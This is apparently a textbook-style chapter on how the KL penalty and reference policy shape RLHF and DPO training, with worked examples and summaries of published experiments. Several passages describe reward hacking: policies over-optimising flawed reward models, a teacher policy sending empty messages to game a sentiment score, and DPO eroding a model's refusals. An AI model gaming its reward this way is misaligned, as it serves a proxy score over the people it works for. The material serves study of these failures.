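The sum $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds over another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. DPO builds its loss from the same formula.

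### Reweighting the four answers

In the sky example, let the rewards for A, B, C and D be 2, 1, 0 and −1. These are the earlier scores minus one, which leaves the solution unchanged. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.40 × e², or 2.96. The weights of B, C and D are 0.82, 0.20 and 0.04. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.01, gives the second row of the table.

| β | A: clear | B: padded | C: confusing | D: wrong | Average reward | KL from the SFT model |
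|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no change) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 1.89 | 0.59 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

Because of the penalty, a policy can score higher by still giving some of the worse answers. At β = 1, a policy that always gave answer A would score 2.00 − 0.92 = 1.08 on the full objective, barely more than the 1.00 for leaving the SFT model unchanged. The policy in the second row scores 1.67 − 0.28 = 1.39.

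We can add an answer E, an excellent explanation with a reward of 3 that the SFT model produces once in a million tries. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy still gives E with a probability below 0.002%, even though it is the best answer available. E becomes more likely than A only when β falls below about 0.078. Its probability rises sharply around that point, from about 5% at β = 0.1 to almost 100% at β = 0.05.

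Lowering β that far would also remove most of the protection against bad answers that the reward model overrates, because the formula boosts high-scoring answers whether or not they are good. Better demonstrations can help without weakening that protection. If SFT raised E's probability to 1%, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would give E about 14% of the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training cannot produce an answer with zero probability under the reference at any β, because the penalty would be infinite. A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer is strictly impossible, but many good answers are rare enough that a normal β rules them out. The reference therefore determines which good answers are worth the penalty, even for a training method that could find them all.

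### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used the KL penalty to improve networks that composed melodies and designed molecules. They first trained a network on existing examples. As with the SFT model in later RLHF work, its weights initialised the network that RL would change, and a frozen copy supplied the probabilities for the penalty.

The researchers had rules of music theory to use as rewards, but doubted that the rules fully described a good melody. Earlier projects had also started RL from a trained model, then let RL overwrite what the model had learned. With the penalty, the network could follow the rules while keeping most of what it had learned from real music. People rated its melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

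*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. In one task, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful style. Labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained to score highly on an automatic sentiment classifier wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

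The same β could lead to quite different KL divergences in different runs, so the team sometimes set a target KL and raised or lowered β by up to 2% per step during training to stay near it. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

A real training run may stop well short of the exact solution given by the formula. Ziegler and colleagues also compared their trained policies with this solution and found that, after two million sampled continuations, the policies still earned noticeably less reward than the best possible policy at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

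A bug in their code showed the limits of the KL penalty. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, which trained the model towards the worst-rated text while still keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the output fluent but couldn't make it acceptable, because the reference model gave some probability to fluent text of that kind.

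Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their penalty on drifting from the SFT model. One was to encourage exploration and stop the policy from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one narrow type of answer. This follows from splitting the penalty into two parts:

$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads probability over many answers. The other term rewards answers that are likely under the reference. Their second reason was to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since its scores are less reliable on other answers.

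Developers can also address this second problem by collecting new comparisons from the changed policy and retraining the reward model. If they train in several rounds, they may also change the reference policy between rounds. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the reference is the SFT model in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint after that.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty differently. They argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong goal, even with a perfect reward and a complete search, because the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tied. They call this distribution collapse.

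Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for a summary, where a user may want only the single best output, because the spread of answers indicates how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

With the penalty, the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each answer. In the sky example, the SFT model gives A a prior probability of 0.40, and the reward raises it to 0.74 at β = 1. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

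Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and this updated distribution. On this reading, more RL can fix a disappointing result if training failed to reach the target distribution, but not if the target itself is wrong because the prior or the reward is poor.

They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments at Anthropic.

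### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so training too hard against it can make answers worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In the sky example, suppose the reward model gives D a score of 3 instead of its true value of −1 because D's false claim that the sky reflects the oceans is fluent.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of D | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
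|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no change) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 2.58 | 0.09 |

True value rises slightly at first because the policy drops the confusing answer C and gives A more often. It then falls as the false answer, D, becomes dominant. The anchor protects poorly here because D is already common in the SFT model's output. If D had started with a probability of one in a million, it would have stayed negligible at every β in the table.

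Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Using human judges would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised SFT policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

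The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial SFT policy, the curve for RL was close to

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back where it began at about 55. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

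Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so even choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves the distribution only about 10 nats. RL needed a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore represent very different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method.

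The KL penalty didn't help much. For every β the researchers tried, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the SFT model. A higher β made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from it that the Bayesian account may matter less in practice than the mathematics suggests, because an explicit penalty and early stopping produce similar results.

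These experiments used models that are now old, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiments by Gao and colleagues as the closest precedent for its own, and notes that they never found a clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the results.

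### Rare answers with enormous scores

Whether the penalty can prevent over-optimisation depends partly on how extreme the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Errors are heavy-tailed when enormous ones are rare but not vanishingly rare. The paper proves that, with such errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

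Suppose a policy usually behaves like the SFT model but occasionally gives an unusual answer that receives an undeserved reward of $t$. If it does this with probability $10/t$, its average reward rises by about 10. The KL penalty depends on how often the SFT model gives such answers.

| Score of the freak answer, $t$ | How often the policy gives it | KL cost if the SFT model's probability is $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
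|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | about 10 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can make the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence from the SFT model by looking for more extreme errors. With the light tail, the gain still requires a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, for light-tailed errors, lowering β produces policies of ever higher true value if the error is independent of an answer's true value and that value has no upper limit.

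They then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

Heavy tails don't appear to be a serious problem for those two models. But the reassuring result may not apply to these models, because it assumes independent errors and the researchers think real errors probably aren't independent. In the sky example, the reward model overrates D because D is fluent and false. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They also note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case.

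### An anchor made by imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether the reference policy is safe, because it only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Suppose careful writers would never claim that the sky reflects the oceans, but a model trained on their answers does so 10% of the time. A policy that makes the claim equally often has zero KL divergence from the model, even though its divergence from the writers is infinite.

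They argue that a good imitator can't rule out unusual behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it copies would in fact avoid. RL can then find and amplify those actions. For an idealised imitator, they prove that a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward in a new situation with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on how simple the situation and the goal are to describe. More training data reduces the danger extremely slowly.

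The team tested whether something similar happens in practice by training a policy to play a teacher in written conversations of 256 tokens. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral, a base model, played the student and also served as the reference. The team capped the KL over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats instead of applying the usual penalty.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the sentiment classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. This avoided the risk of a lower score if the student complained. Almost all the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat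 policy's in 89% of transcript comparisons.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy, which also tended towards silence, was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget didn't reduce the share of empty turns, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

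The experiment is small and supports only part of the theory. Its reference policy was a base model, and SFT on examples of good teaching might have made silence much less likely. But an SFT model is also an imitator, trained on far fewer examples than a base model. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it, and would ask for help when the total of these probabilities is too low. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build one.

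Even a perfect reference policy would not correct a faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage such a reward can do.

### Moving the reference during training

Changing the SFT checkpoint usually changes both the starting policy and the reference, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Ziegler and colleagues trained one news summariser with RL from the pretrained model and another from an SFT model. The first copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time and the second only 30%. Copying kept the first model accurate. The researchers found 29 of its 30 sampled summaries accurate, compared with 20 of 30 for the second. The choice of checkpoint still affected the model's behaviour after RL, but in their general method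 the starting model is also the reference, so either role could explain the difference.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to isolating the reference. In a method called reference resets, training pauses at intervals, replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, and continues from the same weights. Each round multiplies the previous round's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ rounds the exact solution is

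$$\pi_i^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{i\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the solution for the original reference with β divided by $i$. In the sky example, two rounds at β = 1 give the same result as the table's row for β = 0.5, and the rare answer E overtakes A in the thirteenth round. With repeated resets, the original SFT model's low probability for an answer gradually stops keeping that answer rare.

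The researchers compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and reduced β to match. The two methods have identical targets if every round reaches its optimum. Resets did better than the schedule, which did better than a fixed β, so the reference affects the course of training as well as its target. The researchers attribute the advantage of resets to each new reference holding the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, which a weaker pull towards the old SFT model doesn't do.

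### Training without a reference

Some recent methods keep the starting policy but remove the reference. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for RL with verifiable rewards, modifies GRPO and has no KL term in its objective. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long chains of reasoning, also removes the term. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites another project that trained reasoning models with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. It also reports DAPO's argument that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better, so training need not keep it close.

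The penalty is less necessary when a program checks the answers. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it, one of which was to keep the policy producing text that the reward model can score reliably. A program that compares a final number with the correct one is just as reliable on unfamiliar text, although a model may still learn to exploit flaws in a badly written checker.

DAPO still limits individual updates. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes the penalty for leaving the reference from the controls that keep each new policy close to the previous one. DAPO uses clipping to keep successive policies close. Once a token has become 28% more likely than it was when the policy generated the answer, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. But these increases compound, so after ten of them the token would be almost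 twelve times as likely as at the start, and nothing in the objective would bring it back down.

The other reason for the penalty, preventing collapse, still applies. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) addresses the loss of diversity in RL with verifiable rewards by changing how the penalty measures distance from the reference. The usual KL divergence averages over the new policy's answers, so the penalty for abandoning an answer that the reference often gives is limited. If the two distributions are swapped, the penalty becomes infinite when the new policy drops such an answer completely. The paper uses this swapped form and related measures to keep the model's range of answers wide.

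### RL's Razor

On-policy RL, which trains on the model's own current answers, may keep the policy fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a simulated robot task. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward for success or failure and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on the new task and on unrelated older skills.

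The RL models improved on the new tasks with almost no loss of older skills. The SFT models reached similar scores only by forgetting much more, especially in mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

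"RL's Razor" is the researchers' name for their claim that, among the many policies that solve a task, RL tends to find one close to the original model. In the sky example, suppose a checker accepts A and B as correct and rejects C and D. If RL raises the probability of A and B together and keeps their original proportions, the policy ends with 57% A and 43% B, at a KL of 0.36 from the SFT model. Further SFT on demonstrations that all resemble B produces a policy that always gives B, at a KL of 1.20. If the demonstrations all resemble an answer that the model gives once in a million tries, the KL is 13.8. All three policies are always correct, but how far SFT moves the model depends on its demonstrations.

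Two further experiments support this explanation. In the image task, the researchers could calculate the correct set of labels closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other experiment, SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model matched RL. Forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, and the training method mattered mainly because it affected that distribution.

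Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed this to RL's use of negative examples, which push the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing on-policy and offline methods, with and without negative examples. Models trained with on-policy methods stayed closer to the original model, which supports Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation over Lai and colleagues'.

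The evidence comes from fairly small models and tasks with clear successes, and it shows a tendency, not a guaranteed limit. It is also less reassuring for RLHF. When a checker grades answers as pass or fail, the reward in GRPO stops changing the policy once every sampled answer passes, but a reward model's graded scores can keep moving the policy away from the SFT model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which mostly had no KL penalty, the divergence from the SFT model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

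## The reference policy in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, and the reference policy is part of the formula that turns a preference into a training signal. In RLHF, by contrast, a developer can remove the KL penalty and still have a reward to maximise.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it round and asked for which reward a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

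$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

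Putting this difference into Bradley-Terry gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. If $d_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under the reference, the loss, averaged over the preference pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,d_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

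We can check the algebra with the sky example. At β = 1, the optimal policy raised the probability of answer A from 0.40 to 0.737 and cut that of B from 0.30 to 0.203. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.61 for A and −0.39 for B. These values differ from the original rewards of 2 and 1, but the gap between them is still one point. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.39 here, to each value restores the original rewards.

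Researchers call $\beta\,d_\theta(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so DPO can omit it. But the implicit reward depends on the reference as well as the policy, so the same policy with a different reference would have different rewards and a different loss on the same data.

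### How the reference weights each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how the reference acts during training. For each pair, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, and it multiplies both pushes by β and by a weight:

$$\lambda=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

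At the start of training, when the policy and the reference are usually identical, the weight λ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. As the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does, λ shrinks, reaching about 0.05 when the implicit rewards differ by three points. DPO therefore stops pushing on pairs where the policy has moved far enough, but it has no explicit penalty for leaving the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

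Public preference datasets often contain answers from a model that has not been released. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the SFT model that generated the data as the reference if it is available, and otherwise making a reference by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers. They did the latter for Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues, starting from Pythia-2.8B, an open base model. This fine-tuning brings the reference closer to the unknown model that generated the data.

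That fine-tuning step does not replace DPO. On the Reddit summarisation task, further SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved on the original SFT model. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature.

### A correct reward with a wrong ranking

Suppose the SFT model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the preferred answer in a pair and 0.30 to the rejected one. The table shows two possible results of DPO training at β = 1.

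| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Gap in implicit reward | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Both answers lose | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

If training raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers the rejected answer's from 0.30 to 0.20, their implicit rewards are ln(0.12/0.10) = 0.18 and ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still produces the rejected answer more often.

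*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how common this is using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested, including chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, scored below 60%.

They also worked out how low the loss must go before a wrong ranking flips. If $c$ is the logarithm of the reference's probability for the rejected answer divided by its probability for the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when

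$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the table, $c$ is ln 3 and the threshold is 0.29, which neither result reaches. Real answers often have hundreds of tokens, so $c$ can be large and the ranking much harder to flip. With $c=50$ and β = 0.1, the loss on a pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007 to flip its ranking.

Perfect training would still correct most of the pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. If a share α of people prefer $y_w$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of $y_w$ over the other answer by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. When three-quarters of people prefer $y_w$, the factor is 3 at β = 1, which makes the two answers in the table equally likely. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 59,000. Using this formula, Chen and colleagues calculated that Zephyr-7B, an open DPO model, could have reached a ranking accuracy of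 about 99% on one dataset, but its actual accuracy was 42%.

In practice, training stops long before that optimum. Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when its held-out loss was lowest, and after that it began to overfit. It therefore mostly kept the SFT model's ordering of the answers.

A policy that ranks a pair wrongly can still write good answers. Longer texts have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and preferred answers are often longer. Users also read what the policy writes, which is rarely either of the two stored texts. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

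### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The other result in the table, where both answers become less likely, has the lower loss even though the preferred answer fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, and the rejected answer's fell much further. In total, 0.22 of probability moved to other answers, which the pair doesn't cover. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. In RLHF, the policy would start sampling those other answers and the reward model would score them, but DPO has no such check.

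Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. It is benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The effect appeared in training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The result was worse when the small OLMo-1B model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most.

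The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. DPO shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the token vectors have only two numbers and stay fixed, although training changes them too. Let "No", the preferred token, be (1, 0), "Never", the rejected one, be (1.2, 0.5), and "Yes" be (−1, 0). The direction is then (−0.2, −0.5). One step that way lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and "Never" by 0.49, and raises "Yes" by 0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. When two answers are similar, subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour a quite different answer.

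For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Models trained on groups of 512 pairs always showed more displacement when the group's scores were higher, and training on groups with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one text in a pair into the other didn't predict displacement.

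The problem can undo safety training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the same prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model was already fairly safe, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. A starting model that already behaves well and consistently thus generates this kind of pair, which does the most damage.

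Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the effect and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Ready-made pairs drawn from a wide range of models caused no displacement.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes semantic spillover, in which an update to one answer also affects answers with a similar meaning. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that displaced probability tends to move to answers that were already likely, so biases from SFT can determine which answers gain it. In the sky example, the padded answer B might gain probability. These shifts do more harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier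 studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

One remedy is to change the loss. The variant DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference, though *Rethinking DPO* argues that it shares DPO's weakness. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL divergence. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the KL divergence averages $t\log t$ over the reference's answers. That function is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, rather than at $t=1$, where the policy matches the reference.

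This is harmless when the average covers every answer, because the probabilities must sum to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises changes only to the probabilities of answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its reference probability. The loss therefore allows this outcome, though real training may not reach it.

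Their own loss, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. This in effect gives each answer its own β, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. They prove that a function of this type is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In tests on Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed similarly overall.

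### How strong the anchor should be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a controlled test of the reference policy's influence. They used DPO to train two SFT models with about seven billion parameters each, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, built on Llama 2, and varied β. The training data were 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The score in the table is from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own and the result is adjusted for length. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

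| β | Mistral-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B score | Tulu-2-7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Earlier projects had trained both models at β = 0.1, which turned out to be too high. Lowering β, which loosens the constraint keeping the model close to the reference policy, improved the scores up to a point, and then performance fell quickly. The best β for Mistral was 0.01, but at that value Tulu did worse than before DPO.

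The SFT models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly but its policy ranked only 49.5% correctly, so the two disagreed on many pairs. Lowering β steadily improved the policy's rankings, but both models gave their worst answers at β = 0.005, where their rankings were most accurate. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to quality.

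To explain the collapse, Liu and colleagues examined how the probabilities of individual tokens changed. With a weak anchor, DPO changed the probabilities of a few tokens enormously, making some about 22,000 times less likely on average. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer marker lost the most probability, so outputs grew longer. The implicit reward depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a few tokens can account for most of the change.

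The evidence covers only models of about this size and one benchmark with an AI judge. It supports tuning β for each model but gives little reason to expect 0.01 to suit other models.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

Liu and colleagues also tried using a more capable model as the reference while starting from the same SFT models. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40.

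| Reference | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own SFT checkpoint | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

These are the best scores at any β. Each starting model did best with a reference from its own family, and the stronger of the two references didn't help Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining data. A shared vocabulary wasn't necessary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 divide text into different tokens. The comparison covered only four combinations, so similarity is a reasonable guess that needs more testing.

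The best β with a well-matched reference was 1.0, at least fifty times higher than with the SFT model as the reference. A high β pulls the policy's preferences between the two answers towards those of the reference. Mistral's final score was within half a point of its reference model's. Much of its gain may therefore have come from imitating a better model, and the preference labels may have added less than one would infer from the table.

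### Updating the reference or looking ahead

A developer without a stronger model can update the reference during training. TR-DPO, a 2024 method from Gorbatovski and colleagues, resets it using the current policy. The argument is that a fixed SFT model holds back the policy it is meant to help improve. In the earlier example, the preferred answer gained, and its odds relative to the other answer rose from 1:3 to 3:5, a factor of 1.8. If the reference moves to this new policy and training achieves the same factor again, the odds become 1.08:1 and the ranking flips. With the original reference, flipping the ranking requires a loss of 0.29 or lower, by which point the pair's weight has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.25.

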